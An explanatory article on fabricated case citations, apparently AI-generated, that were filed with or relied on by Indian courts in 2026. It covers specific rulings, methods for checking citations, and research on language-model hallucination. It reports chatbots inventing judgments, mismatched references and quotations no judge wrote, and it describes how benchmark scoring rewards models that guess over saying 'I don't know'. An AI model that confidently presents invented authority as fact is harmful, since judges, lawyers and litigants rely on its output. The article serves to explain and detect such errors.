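# Fake case citations in AI-drafted petitions before India's Supreme Court

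## The hearing of 17 February 2026 and the courts behind it

A fake citation is a reference to a court judgment that names an invented case, puts the wrong case name on a real law-report reference, or attributes to a real judgment a quotation that no judge wrote. Lawyers miscited cases long before computers, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such mistakes much easier to make because they can produce a convincing judgment, with parties and a page number, in seconds.

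In February 2026, the Chief Justice of India's Supreme Court objected during a hearing to petitions drafted with AI. *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026) reports that on 2 July the court ruled that an advocate who cites fake precedents generated by AI commits misconduct, and that judgments based on them are void. A precedent is an earlier judgment that a court must or may follow. Also in 2026, a committee of the court published draft regulations on the use of AI in courts.

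### A petition about political speech

The February remarks were an aside in an unrelated case, *Roop Rekha Verma v. Union of India*, which Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices B.V. Nagarathna and Joymalya Bagchi heard on Tuesday 17 February. Verma, a former professor at Lucknow University, and eleven others, including former civil servants and diplomats, wanted the court to frame guidelines on what public office holders may say in public.

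A petition asks a court in writing for an order and sets out the facts and legal grounds for it. Verma's was a public interest petition, which lets people sue on behalf of the public without having suffered a wrong themselves. She and the others filed it under Article 32 of the Constitution, which allows anyone to go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right. According to Lokmat Times' *'Not in present form'* (2026), they had collected nearly thirty public statements they found troubling, made by Assam's chief minister Himanta Biswa Sarma and other politicians and officials.

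Rediff's *SC asks political leaders to foster fraternity, refuses PIL on political speeches* (2026) reported that Kant told Kapil Sibal, the senior advocate who argued the case, that the petition seemed to pick out individuals from one party. Rediff said the court refused to entertain the petition. Lokmat Times reported that the bench called it "casually drafted" and adjourned for two weeks so that the petitioners could file a modified version. The two accounts are compatible, because the judges would not hear the petition as it stood but left the case open.

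NDTV's *Mercy vs Mankind* reports that the court began discussing AI after noting that the lawyers had drafted the petition in haste. None of the reports suggests that Verma's petition contained a fake citation or that a chatbot wrote it. Verdictum's *Political Leaders Must Ultimately Foster Fraternity*, which reproduces the exchange with Sibal at length, does not mention AI.

The judges' aside drew extra attention because India was hosting the AI Impact Summit, a large international conference, in Delhi that week. The Pioneer's *SC concerned over lawyers using AI tools to file petitions* (2026) opened by contrasting the government's promotion of AI with the judges' complaint about it.

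### What each judge said

Kant's remark about lawyers using AI was the most widely reported. The Wire, quoting the legal news site LiveLaw, describes him as alarmed that "some of the lawyers have started AI to draft" and adding, "It is absolutely uncalled for." NDTV, The Pioneer, India TV and The Tribune's *SC expresses concern over lawyers using AI tools to draft petitions* give a smoother version of the same sentence and attribute it to the whole bench. The wording in these four is so close that they probably shared an agency report, and they should not count as four independent sources. *Supreme Court flags 'alarming' trend of lawyers using AI to draft petitions*, Roy's report for the legal news site Bar and Bench, quotes Kant as having been "alarmingly told" that some lawyers were using AI for drafting, but does not include the words "absolutely uncalled for".

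Nagarathna gave the example that made the headlines, a nonexistent case called "Mercy vs Mankind". NDTV reported that a lawyer arguing before her had once cited it, while The Tribune reported that she had come across it recently. No outlet identifies the matter in which it appeared, gives the reference that accompanied it, or explains how the lawyer got it. Given the context in which she raised it, it is only a fair guess that AI invented the case.

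Kant then recalled a similar incident in Justice Dipankar Datta's court, another bench of the Supreme Court. Roy and NDTV quote him as saying that none of the precedents cited there had ever existed. LiveLaw, The Tribune and The Pioneer report, in nearly the same words, that he said "not one" but a series of such judgments had been cited, so many of the other citations could have been real.

Kant was probably thinking of *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara Asset Reconstruction*, an insolvency dispute, although none of the reports names the case. In November 2025, Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court to examine claim that imaginary AI-generated case laws were cited* described the allegation that a hotel promoter's rejoinder, the document that answers the other side's reply, contained more than a hundred fabricated or possibly AI-generated cases. LatestLaws identifies the bench as Datta and Justice Augustine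 George Masih. It reports that Neeraj Kishan Kaul, the senior advocate for Omkara, said the rejoinder cited some judgments that did not exist, repeated one ruling under different legal propositions, and relied on decisions that never dealt with the point. If Kant had this case in mind, the "series" wording fits it better than "all", because the last two complaints are about the misuse of real judgments.

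Nagarathna also said that some lawyers cite real Supreme Court judgments but attribute to them passages that the judgments do not contain, which puts an additional burden on judges. This is arguably the more worrying problem for a working judge, because a search for the case name will not catch it. Someone has to open the judgment and look for the passage.

Bagchi complained that special leave petitions, in which a losing party asks the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, now consist largely of long quotations from earlier judgments, with little argument of their own. He held up Ashok Kumar Sen, a senior advocate of an earlier generation, as a model of precise and concise drafting. In the reports, Bagchi does not blame AI for the decline, and lawyers can string together extracts without it.

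These remarks were made on 17 February, though some later accounts put them in March. The Wire dates the hearing to 17 February, and Lokmat Times published its agency story on the petition at 5.35 that afternoon. The confusion very likely comes from two later orders. Law and Other Things, a blog on Indian law, describes one of 27 February, about a trial court in Andhra Pradesh that had relied on four invented judgments, and another of 26 March, which treated such judgments as a worldwide problem. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reported the February order only on 2 March. Both orders came from Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, neither of whom sat on 17 February.

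### The courts, and why a precedent binds

India has a single hierarchy of courts, unlike the United States, which has separate federal and state systems. Trial courts, at the lowest level, sit in the districts, take evidence and decide most cases. The 25 High Courts above them are each responsible for one or more states or territories. They hear appeals, supervise the lower courts and can take constitutional petitions directly. The Supreme Court in Delhi hears appeals from all the High Courts, as well as petitions such as Verma's. Its judges usually sit in benches of two or three, with larger benches for major constitutional questions.

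Alongside these courts, India has tribunals, specialist bodies that Parliament has created for particular fields. The National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT), for example, hears corporate insolvency cases. Appeals go to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT), and from there to the Supreme Court on questions of law.

Under Article 141 of the Constitution, the law that the Supreme Court declares binds every other court in India. A High Court's rulings bind the trial courts in its own territory and may persuade courts elsewhere. Within the Supreme Court, a smaller bench must follow a larger one. The binding part of a judgment is its *ratio decidendi*, the legal reasoning on which the result depends. Other comments in a judgment, called *obiter dicta*, do not bind in the same way, although High Courts give great weight to those of the Supreme Court.

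A fake citation can do more harm than an ordinary bad argument because a trial judge can reject a lawyer's weak reasoning but must follow a Supreme Court ruling on the point, however odd it looks. If the ruling is fake and the judge believes it is real, the judge will decide the case on it.

### An oral observation and an order

Indian judges often speak at length during hearings, and the press reports their remarks almost live. Judges may be testing an argument, venting frustration or hinting at where the bench is heading. These oral observations are not law under Article 141, because the court declares law through its judgments and orders. They are not even *obiter dicta*, which appear in a written judgment. The Supreme Court addressed the distinction in 2021, in *Election Commission of India v. M.R. Vijaya Bhaskar*, when the Election Commission asked it to strike out a Madras High Court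 remark that the Commission's officials should probably face murder charges for allowing election rallies during the pandemic. The Supreme Court answered that there was nothing to strike out, since oral remarks are not part of the official judicial record.

Chief Justice Kant's remarks on AI would have legal force only if they had entered a written order, and there is no confirmation that they did. The only directions Verdictum reports from the bench are for a proper petition and a new listing after two weeks. None of the press reports quotes an order from that day that mentions AI. Without a written order, no advocate could be punished for disobeying the remarks, and no trial judge could cite them as authority.

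In January, the Bombay High Court ordered a litigant to pay ₹50,000 in costs for unverified AI-generated submissions, Bar and Bench reported. On 27 February, ten days after the Verma hearing, a two-judge bench issued an order that began formal proceedings and sent notices to the attorney general, the solicitor general and the body that regulates advocates, according to *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026). That order carries more legal weight than the three judges' remarks at the Verma hearing.

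In practice a Chief Justice's displeasure still matters, and Kant also heads the court's administration. In December 2025 he and Bagchi declined to hear a petition from Kartikeya Rawal, who wanted judicial safeguards against unregulated AI in the justice system. According to The Week's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary* (2025), the bench preferred to handle the matter administratively. An advocate could reasonably have taken the February remarks as a sign that rules were coming.

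### Did Kant object to AI, or to unchecked AI?

Taken literally, the remarks condemn AI drafting altogether. In the LiveLaw version, Kant is alarmed that lawyers have started to draft with AI, and he calls this "absolutely uncalled for" without saying that it would be acceptable if they checked the results. Bagchi's lament also fits this reading fairly well, since a petition can be little more than a series of extracts even when every extract is accurate.

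But every example Kant and Nagarathna gave was of a false reference, and the burden Nagarathna described was that of checking. Roy wrote that the court was seeing pleadings generated with AI "without proper verification". That phrase would make the narrower complaint explicit if it were a quotation from the bench, but it is the reporter's own wording.

Kant's earlier statements are better evidence. At the Rawal hearing in December, he said that lawyers and judges have a duty to verify AI-generated case law, The Week reported. Such a duty makes sense only if some use of AI is legitimate. He also said of the judges' own practice, "We use it in a very over-conscious manner" (Roy, 2025, *We Are Cautious*). The Tribune points out that the Supreme Court uses AI to translate its judgments and manage cases. That shows the court has no general aversion to the technology, but it is weak evidence of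 the court's view on AI-drafted pleadings, because translating a finished judgment is different from composing an argument.

The narrower reading is more likely what Kant meant. It also later acquired legal force, since the July ruling condemned citing fake precedents, not using AI to draft. But his words were broader, and an advocate who saw only the next day's headlines had good reason to think that the Chief Justice wanted AI kept out of drafting entirely.

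### How to read an Indian citation

Indian lawyers identify a judgment by the names of the parties and a reference showing where to find it. In the reference "(2019) 16 SCC 528", SCC stands for *Supreme Court Cases*, a commercially published series of law reports. The judgment is in volume 16 for 2019, at page 528. The year is that of the volume, so the court may have decided the case earlier.

Several publishers report the same judgments, so one case can have several citations. *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the 1973 ruling that Parliament may not destroy the basic structure of the Constitution, is both "(1973) 4 SCC 225" and "AIR 1973 SC 1461", the second from the *All India Reporter*. A reader with access to only one series can struggle to match the two citations.

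In 2023 the Supreme Court began assigning its own numbers to its judgments, called neutral citations because they do not depend on any publisher. In "2026 INSC 668", 2026 is the year, INSC is the code for the Supreme Court of India, and 668 is the judgment's serial number for that year. The citation has no page number, so lawyers refer to numbered paragraphs. High Courts have similar systems with their own codes.

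Both formats are simple enough that anyone who has seen a few dozen citations can write another that looks right, and the figures don't show whether the judgment exists. The reference also omits the parties' names, so a real number can end up beside the wrong case or one that never existed.

### Who files, and who disciplines

An advocate in India is a lawyer enrolled under the Advocates Act, 1961. Advocates may practise in courts across the country, but only an advocate-on-record (AoR) may file a case for a client in the Supreme Court. To become an AoR, an advocate must practise for several years, train for a year with an existing AoR and pass the court's examination.

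The AoR often does not argue the case. In the Verma matter Sibal spoke, while Fuzail Ahmad Ayyubi filed the petition as AoR. A junior lawyer or the client's own legal team may have written the first draft, but the AoR is the one identifiable person who answers to the court for what is filed. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that in October 2026 the court criticised an AoR who had blamed the clients for a compilation of allegedly fake judgments and, in the court's view, feigned ignorance of its contents.

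Bar councils are mainly responsible for professional discipline. The Bar Council of India (BCI), a statutory body, sets standards of conduct for the profession, which Pandit and Zaffar put at roughly 1.8 million lawyers. State bar councils enrol advocates and ordinarily hear complaints against them first. Their disciplinary committees can reprimand advocates, suspend them from practice or remove their names from the roll. Appeals go to the BCI and then to the Supreme Court.

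### Fifty-eight million cases

India's courts are badly short of time. In November 2026, Mohanty (2026) reported 5.8 crore (58 million) pending cases in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*. More than 7,300 posts in the district judiciary and nearly 300 in the High Courts were vacant.

The Supreme Court accounts for a small share of the backlog. In July 2026 it had just over 96,000 of the 56.4 million pending cases, according to government figures reported in Pandey's *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court*. The district and subordinate courts had 49.8 million, close to nine in ten, and 81,275 of those were more than thirty years old, according to Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. The backlog is heaviest in the courts with the least freedom to depart from a Supreme Court precedent.

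Pandit and Zaffar say judges and lawyers turn to AI because of the backlog. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and an advocate with a deadline has reason to use AI even without a backlog. AI's effect on the courts' workload is easier to observe. Pandit and Zaffar report that Kant has remarked from the bench that AI is adding to the courts' work, because staff must now check that the judgments cited in a filing exist before the case can go on.

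## Kinds of fake citation and the checks that catch them

Court staff who check only that a cited judgment exists will catch invented judgments but miss false claims about real ones.

### Invented cases, mismatched citations and invented passages

An invented case is a citation to a judgment that does not exist. A mismatched citation puts the wrong case name on a real law-report reference, so the reference leads to a judgment between other parties, usually on another subject. An invented passage is a quotation that does not appear in the cited judgment, although the case name, number, court and date may all be correct.

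Lawyers also mistype references. In *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), a fresh order in an insolvency case that the Supreme Court had sent back, the National Company Law Tribunal recorded that the bank relied on *Himachal Pradesh Financial Corporation v. Pawna Corporation* at "(2015) 5 SCC 6/7". Law reports have no page 6/7, so someone most likely misread or mistyped 617.

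A citation error is a slip, not a fake, if correcting the number leads to the named judgment and that judgment contains what the lawyer attributed to it. No correction will lead to an invented case. This test matters most for mismatched citations, because a real citation with one wrong digit, like an invented one, can lead to a real judgment between unrelated parties.

Citing a real case for something it does not hold becomes a fake citation only when the lawyer attributes to the judges words they did not write. Essel Infraprojects, which the bank was pursuing as guarantor of a loan, relied on *Lata Construction v. Rameshchandra Ramniklal Shah* to argue that a 2017 loan letter had replaced its guarantee. The National Company Law Tribunal read that case as requiring the new contract to replace the old one so completely that the two cannot stand together, and found that the letter and the guarantee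 could stand together. Essel lost the point, but everyone involved could read the judgment and argue about what it meant.

An overruled case is also real, and was once good law. In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people detained during the Emergency could not ask the courts for release. A nine-judge bench overruled it in 2017. A citation that presents the case as good law today will pass every check of name, number and wording.

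A precedent that a person deliberately forged can look exactly like one a chatbot invented. The difference is whether the person who supplied it knew it was fake, which a database search cannot reveal.

### The six authorities in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India examined six citations themselves and made a finding on each. The citations came from the tribunal's first order in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (Sinha, 2024). Madhu Sinha, the tribunal member who wrote the order, had used each one to answer a different objection from the company.

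| Authority as the tribunal cited it | Point the tribunal drew from it | What the Supreme Court found | Cheapest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | A guarantee stays enforceable while the debt is valid | Mismatched citation and invented passage | Look up the reference |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Asking for more security does not cancel the first guarantee | Real case, invented passage | Read the judgment for the passage |
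| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | A guarantee survives a corporate restructuring | Invented case | Look up the reference |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | A petition can succeed without stating the date of default | Invented case | Look up the reference |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | A secured creditor keeps its rights when the property passes to another company | Real case, invented passage | Read the judgment for the passage |
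| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | A general power of attorney covers insolvency proceedings | Invented case | Look up the reference |

Looking up the reference exposes four of the six. The same search is misleading for *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*, because each case exists under the name and number cited.

The judges labelled the three invented cases "Non-existent citation", which strictly describes the reference. If another judgment began at one of those pages, the citation would be mismatched instead. The judges gave the true name of the case behind the *Shree Ram* reference but named no case for these three, so they most likely found no judgment at those pages.

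The reference given for *Shree Ram* belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki* (2020), an eight-page order of the Supreme Court of India. The chairman and vice-chairman of an engineering college had appealed, and the court set aside a High Court direction to the police to register a criminal case. The order has nothing to do with guarantees, and the words "Criminal Appellate Jurisdiction" are at the top of its first page. The tribunal probably didn't mistype the number of a real State Bank case, because the bank was defending the tribunal's order and had every reason to produce that case if it existed. The Supreme Court recorded that nobody disputed that the authorities were false.

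The wording of the passages should have raised doubts. The one credited to *Shree Ram* begins "the Supreme Court upheld the enforceability of corporate guarantees", and several others open with "The Court held" or "The Court emphasized". Judges rarely describe their own rulings this way. Editors do in headnotes, the summaries printed above judgments in law reports, yet Sinha set the text out as quotation. The first two passages also seem to conflict. The first describes a guarantee as "an independent contract", while the second, in the next paragraph of the order, describes another guarantee as "dependent on the underlying transaction". A guarantee can be a separate contract and still depend on a valid debt, but a reader who noticed the tension would have had a reason to open the judgments.

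The appellate tribunal, the NCLAT, repeated the names and references of all six fakes in its 2025 judgment, and the Supreme Court reproduced them in 2026 to reject them. A text search for *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* can therefore turn up genuine judgments that mention it. Such a hit proves only that somebody has cited the case, so the checker has to find the cited judgment itself.

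### The checks in order

The first step is to look up the reference in the series it names or in a database that carries that series. If nothing appears, the checker should search for the parties' names, the court and the approximate date before drawing a conclusion. If the case still cannot be found, it should stay out of the petition until someone produces a copy.

The next step is to match the name, court and date. An unfamiliar reference or a year that is out by one is weak evidence of a fake, because a real judgment can have many references with different years. Indian Kanoon, a free private website, lists more than twenty references for the Supreme Court of India's *State Of M.P vs Madanlal* (2015), some dated 2015 and others 2016. Two of them are to different volumes of *Supreme Court Cases* (SCC). Different parties, or a criminal appeal where the lawyer described a banking dispute,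 are much stronger evidence.

The checker then has to find the quoted paragraph. Paragraph numbers are not always reliable because they can change between editions. In a copyright case about SCC, its publisher told the Supreme Court of India that the paragraph numbers, footnote numbers and cross-references were part of its own copy-editing. "Paragraph 12" in SCC may therefore be a different paragraph in the court's own file. Searching for a few distinctive words from the quotation is safer.

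Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* says that an invented holding attributed to a real case is nearly impossible to detect without reading the whole judgment to confirm that the holding isn't there. This is fair when the lawyer has paraphrased, because the checker has no exact words to search for. It is too pessimistic about direct quotations, which a text search can check in seconds if the judgment file has clean text.

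Many digital files of judgments contain errors that can make a search miss a real passage. The National Digital Library of India has a headnote to a customs decision, supplied by the Supreme Court of India, in which a company's bank guarantees are "famished" by banks, evidently a scanning error for "furnished". A search for "furnished" would miss it. If a phrase does not turn up, the checker should try two or three others and then read the judgment before concluding that the passage is invented.

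The fourth step is to read the passage in context, because it may be a lawyer's argument, a dissent or a quotation from another case. In *M. Subramaniam*, for example, the Supreme Court of India wrote only ten numbered paragraphs of its own, but it also quoted paragraphs 11 to 18 of an earlier judgment, *Sakiri Vasu v. State of Uttar Pradesh*. A lawyer who cites "paragraph 17 of *M. Subramaniam*" would be crediting real words to the wrong case. The passage would still be useful because the court was following *Sakiri Vasu*, but the lawyer should cite that judgment as its source.

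Finally, the checker looks at how later courts have treated the case. Indian Kanoon counts later citations and lists 2,689 for its copy of *M. Subramaniam vs S. Janaki* (Khanna, 2020). That count shows that lawyers and judges use the case heavily, but not whether any of them doubted it. The checker also has to look for a later judgment, especially from a larger bench, that overrules or limits the case.

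When several people work on a petition, each may assume that another has opened the judgments, so it helps to keep a log of who checked each authority.

### Where to look

On 13 February 2026, four days before Chief Justice Kant's remarks about AI drafting, a lawyer before another bench of the Supreme Court admitted taking judgments from articles on websites. Shrivastava (2026), in *Lawyer Has Duty To Cross-Verify*, reports that Justice Nagarathna told him to go to the judgment itself and pointed to the official series, the *Supreme Court Reports* (SCR) for the Supreme Court and the *Indian Law Reports* (ILR) for the High Courts.

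The Supreme Court publishes the SCR free online as the Digital Supreme Court Reports, which are especially useful for converting one kind of reference into another. For instance, the official report of a bail judgment by the Supreme Court of India (2024) lists each case cited with its SCR, SCC and neutral references side by side. It also records whether the judges "relied upon" the case or merely "referred to" it. These entries show how the judgment used earlier cases, but to find out what happened to it afterwards, the reader must search for later cases that cite it.

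A real case may be missing from the official reports (SCR). The court marked *M. Subramaniam* "Non-reportable", a label for decisions it does not select for official reporting, but SCC published it anyway. The court's website is a better place to look for such orders, and users can search it by case number, party, judge or date. An SCC page number will not help much there, so the checker first needs the parties' names or another identifying detail.

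The free eCourts judgment portal lets users search High Court judgments by words in the text. A separate eCourts service finds district court cases by case number or party name. Both are official, but their coverage depends on what each court has uploaded, and older material can be incomplete or poorly scanned. An empty result for a recent Supreme Court judgment is therefore stronger evidence of a fake citation than one for a district court order from the 1980s.

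Indian Kanoon is quick and needs no subscription, so it is a natural place to start. But its page for *M. Subramaniam* lists only an *All India Reporter* online number and omits both SCC references, so someone checking the real citation "2020 SCC OnLine SC 341" there would not find a match. The site also places AI tools beside the judgments, including one for chatting with a document. A checker should use the judgment's text, not a generated answer about it.

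Paid databases such as SCC Online and Manupatra make citations easier to check. They link parallel references, carry edited text and help trace how later courts treated a case. SCC Online is also the obvious place to check an "SCC OnLine" number, since its publisher assigns those numbers. The main limits of these databases are their cost and the material their editors add, since a lawyer can mistake a headnote for the judges' words. When the exact wording matters, it is better to quote from the court's own signed copy.

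### How long would twenty authorities take?

Checking a petition with 20 authorities would take roughly six and a half hours, at 20 minutes per case: three to look up the reference and match the details, three to find the quoted passage, ten to read around it and four to check how later courts have treated the case. These times are assumptions, based on one quotation per authority, searchable judgments, a paid database and a person who knows how to use it.

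A lawyer should do much of this work anyway. Looking up the cases and finding the passages takes the first two hours, and would have exposed all six false authorities in the Essel order. The remaining time goes into checking that genuine cases support the argument. A drafter who has already read the judgments can skip most of the ten minutes of reading and finish in a little over three hours.

The estimate can also be too low. Each failed search might add 15 minutes while the checker tries other spellings and law reports. Someone using only free sources could need twice as long overall. Constitutional judgments may also take longer to check because they can run to hundreds of pages.

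### How does a court know that AI was responsible?

None of these checks shows who or what made the error. The best evidence is an admission by the person who used the program, or a saved conversation in which the false citation first appears. Drafts and browser records could also help. Without such evidence, a court has to infer the source of the error from the citations and the circumstances.

*Pooja Ramesh Singh* rests on that kind of inference. Madhavi Divan, the senior advocate challenging the tribunal's order, said that the authorities were "probably AI-generated". The Supreme Court of India omitted "probably" in its own findings and referred to "AI-generated paragraphs". The judgment does not name any program or include a statement from the tribunal's members about how they found the cases.

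The bank filed an affidavit, a sworn written statement, saying that its lawyers had not cited these judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank was in a much better position to know what its lawyers had done than how the tribunal did its research, which could have led the tribunal to a chatbot or a bad article.

AI is still by far the most likely source. The order combined real cases, invented cases and a real number under the wrong case name, and every passage stated exactly the point the tribunal needed. Language models are known to make this mixture of errors. A person could have made up the citations, but it is hard to see why a tribunal would forge six precedents when it could have relied on the wording of the guarantee.

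Less is known about the other Supreme Court matters. The lawyer who appeared on 13 February blamed website articles. If that was true, he may never have used a chatbot, though the writer of an article may have. Shrivastava nevertheless reports that the bench spoke of an additional duty, "because of artificial intelligence", to tell real judgments from "deep fake" ones.

In *Heart and Soul Entertainment v. Deepak Bahry*, heard on 20 March, a company director asked the Supreme Court of India (2026) to remove a High Court's remarks about the citation of a nonexistent judgment. This appears to be the order that Law and Other Things dates to 26 March. The director denied citing the judgment, and the judges chose not to examine the question. According to LiveLaw's *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant Not Just In India*, they removed the remarks "as a matter of indulgence". A different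 bench decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. Because the order in *Heart and Soul* does not settle who cited the judgment, it is poor evidence that AI invented it.

In *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, the hotel insolvency dispute, the promoters' senior counsel accepted responsibility for the disputed compilation and asked for forgiveness on the promoters' behalf. This makes the complaint about AI-generated cases more credible, but it does not establish what produced the false cases. Thyagarajan notes that the October 2026 judgment neither identified the disputed cases nor separately found that AI had generated particular ones.

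### The reference dated 1071

The Supreme Court of India's order of 27 February 2026 in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* is harder to classify. The Supreme Court listed the four authorities cited by the Andhra Pradesh trial court, all of which the losing side had called fake. It printed one of them as *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, "(1071) 2 SCC 68", which dates the case almost nine centuries before the Supreme Court was established.

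JurisOptima's online summary, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, gives the year as 1971, which is almost certainly the intended year where the Supreme Court's order has 1071. The trial judge may have written 1071 and the Supreme Court copied it, or a typist may have introduced the error later. The order contains no note either way. An impossible year is poor evidence of AI use, because people often mistype digits and language models usually produce references that look correct.

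Correcting the year does not answer the objection that the judgment did not exist. It also does not show which kind of fake this was. Unlike in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the judges did not say what they found at each reference. *Chidambaram Pillai* could be an invented case, or "(1971) 2 SCC 68" could belong to a judgment with another name. The same doubt applies to the other three authorities.

The Supreme Court of India wrote that the High Court had "realized" that the judgments were AI-generated, but it did not explain how the High Court reached that view or quote an admission from the trial judge. Evidence of whether AI generated the judgments would have to come from the High Court's record or from the judge who wrote the original order.

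## Why language models invent case law, and how often

The same process in a language model can produce all three kinds of fake citation found in the Essel order. Computer scientists call plausible output from a language model a hallucination if it is false or has no source.

### How a model writes a citation

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is to follow a piece of text. Tokens are short words or fragments of words and numbers. To write a sentence, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and calculates again. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next in those documents. After this stage, called pretraining, the model has only those numbers to work from, with no stored law reports to consult.

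One of the invented cases in that order was *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528. If a model wrote it, it probably started with a bank because the question concerns a guarantee, and ICICI is one of India's largest banks. A "v." almost always follows, then a company name, a year in brackets, a volume number, the letters SCC and a page number. Models rarely get this form wrong because it appears so often in their training text.

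The page number is harder to get right. A judgment begins at page 528 because other material fills the 527 pages before it, so nobody could work out the number from the subject or the parties' names. Unless the training text put the case name beside that number, preferably many times, hundreds of page numbers are about equally likely. The model picks one anyway, and the result looks as reliable as "AIR 1973 SC 1461" after *Kesavananda Bharati*, a pairing lawyers have written thousands of times.

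Once a false case name is in the text, the model also continues from it as it would from a real one, adding a plausible bench, date and holding. Asking the chatbot for a copy of the judgment does not verify the case, because the chatbot may invent that too. ChatGPT did this for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, according to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions.

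Invented passages probably arise the same way. Headnotes, textbooks and news reports all describe what courts held, so a model can learn that style from plenty of text. That would explain why the "quotations" in the Essel order read like an editor's summary.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of these errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In their main example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays, like page numbers in case citations, follow no pattern that a model could learn.

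The proof by Kalai and colleagues first relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting test, half the statements are true and half are false, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above a set threshold. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in this test, apart from some small corrections. Models seldom misspell words because spelling has patterns that help them sort correct spellings from incorrect ones. They have no such patterns to use for arbitrary facts that were missing from the training text.

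"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training data. Suppose a clerk lists 100 citations from recent petitions, and 20 of them are to cases that appear only once on the list. Turing's method then estimates about a 20% chance that the next citation will be to a case not on the list. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

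The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. It is small for a calibrated model, which is like a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains seven times in ten. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors but would be very badly calibrated.

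The third term weakens the result when the body of law is small. It subtracts half a percentage point from the bound with a billion examples, but almost 12 points with a million. If 10% of a million case references appeared only once, the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

Kalai and Vempala published a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which mentioned lawyers fined for citing invented cases. The later version adds questions and the option of not answering. It still assumes each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be written in several ways. Indian judgments are a clear example, since each can have many citations.

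Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the stronger claim in *Non-existent citations, real consequences*, an analysis of the Essel case by the Indian researchers Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel, that no future version of the technology will eliminate hallucination.

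### Why finished chatbots still guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of progress at this stage reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving the right page number on a test that awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. It scores 0.05 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know." Guessing raises the average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so developers who choose the version with the best score will tend to choose one that guesses.

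Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering earns more than zero points on average only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t, the confidence threshold. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). At 60% confidence, a model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should respond that it doesn't know. At 80% it would gain 0.2 points, and at 75% either choice would average zero. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams apply the same principle by deducting marks for wrong answers.

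A threshold of 0.75 would be far too low for a petition. At that threshold, one fake citation cancels out three good ones, but an advocate who files a single fake may face a misconduct charge. At a threshold of 0.99, the penalty for each mistake would be 99 points.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training after the first stage reduced hallucinations, so this later training can reduce them as well as increase them.

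### What search changes

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, and legal research products search a collection of judgments. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The program turns the question into a search, gives the model the documents it finds and asks for an answer based on them. If the right judgment is among them, the model can copy its name and number instead of reconstructing them from training, which removes the main cause of invented cases.

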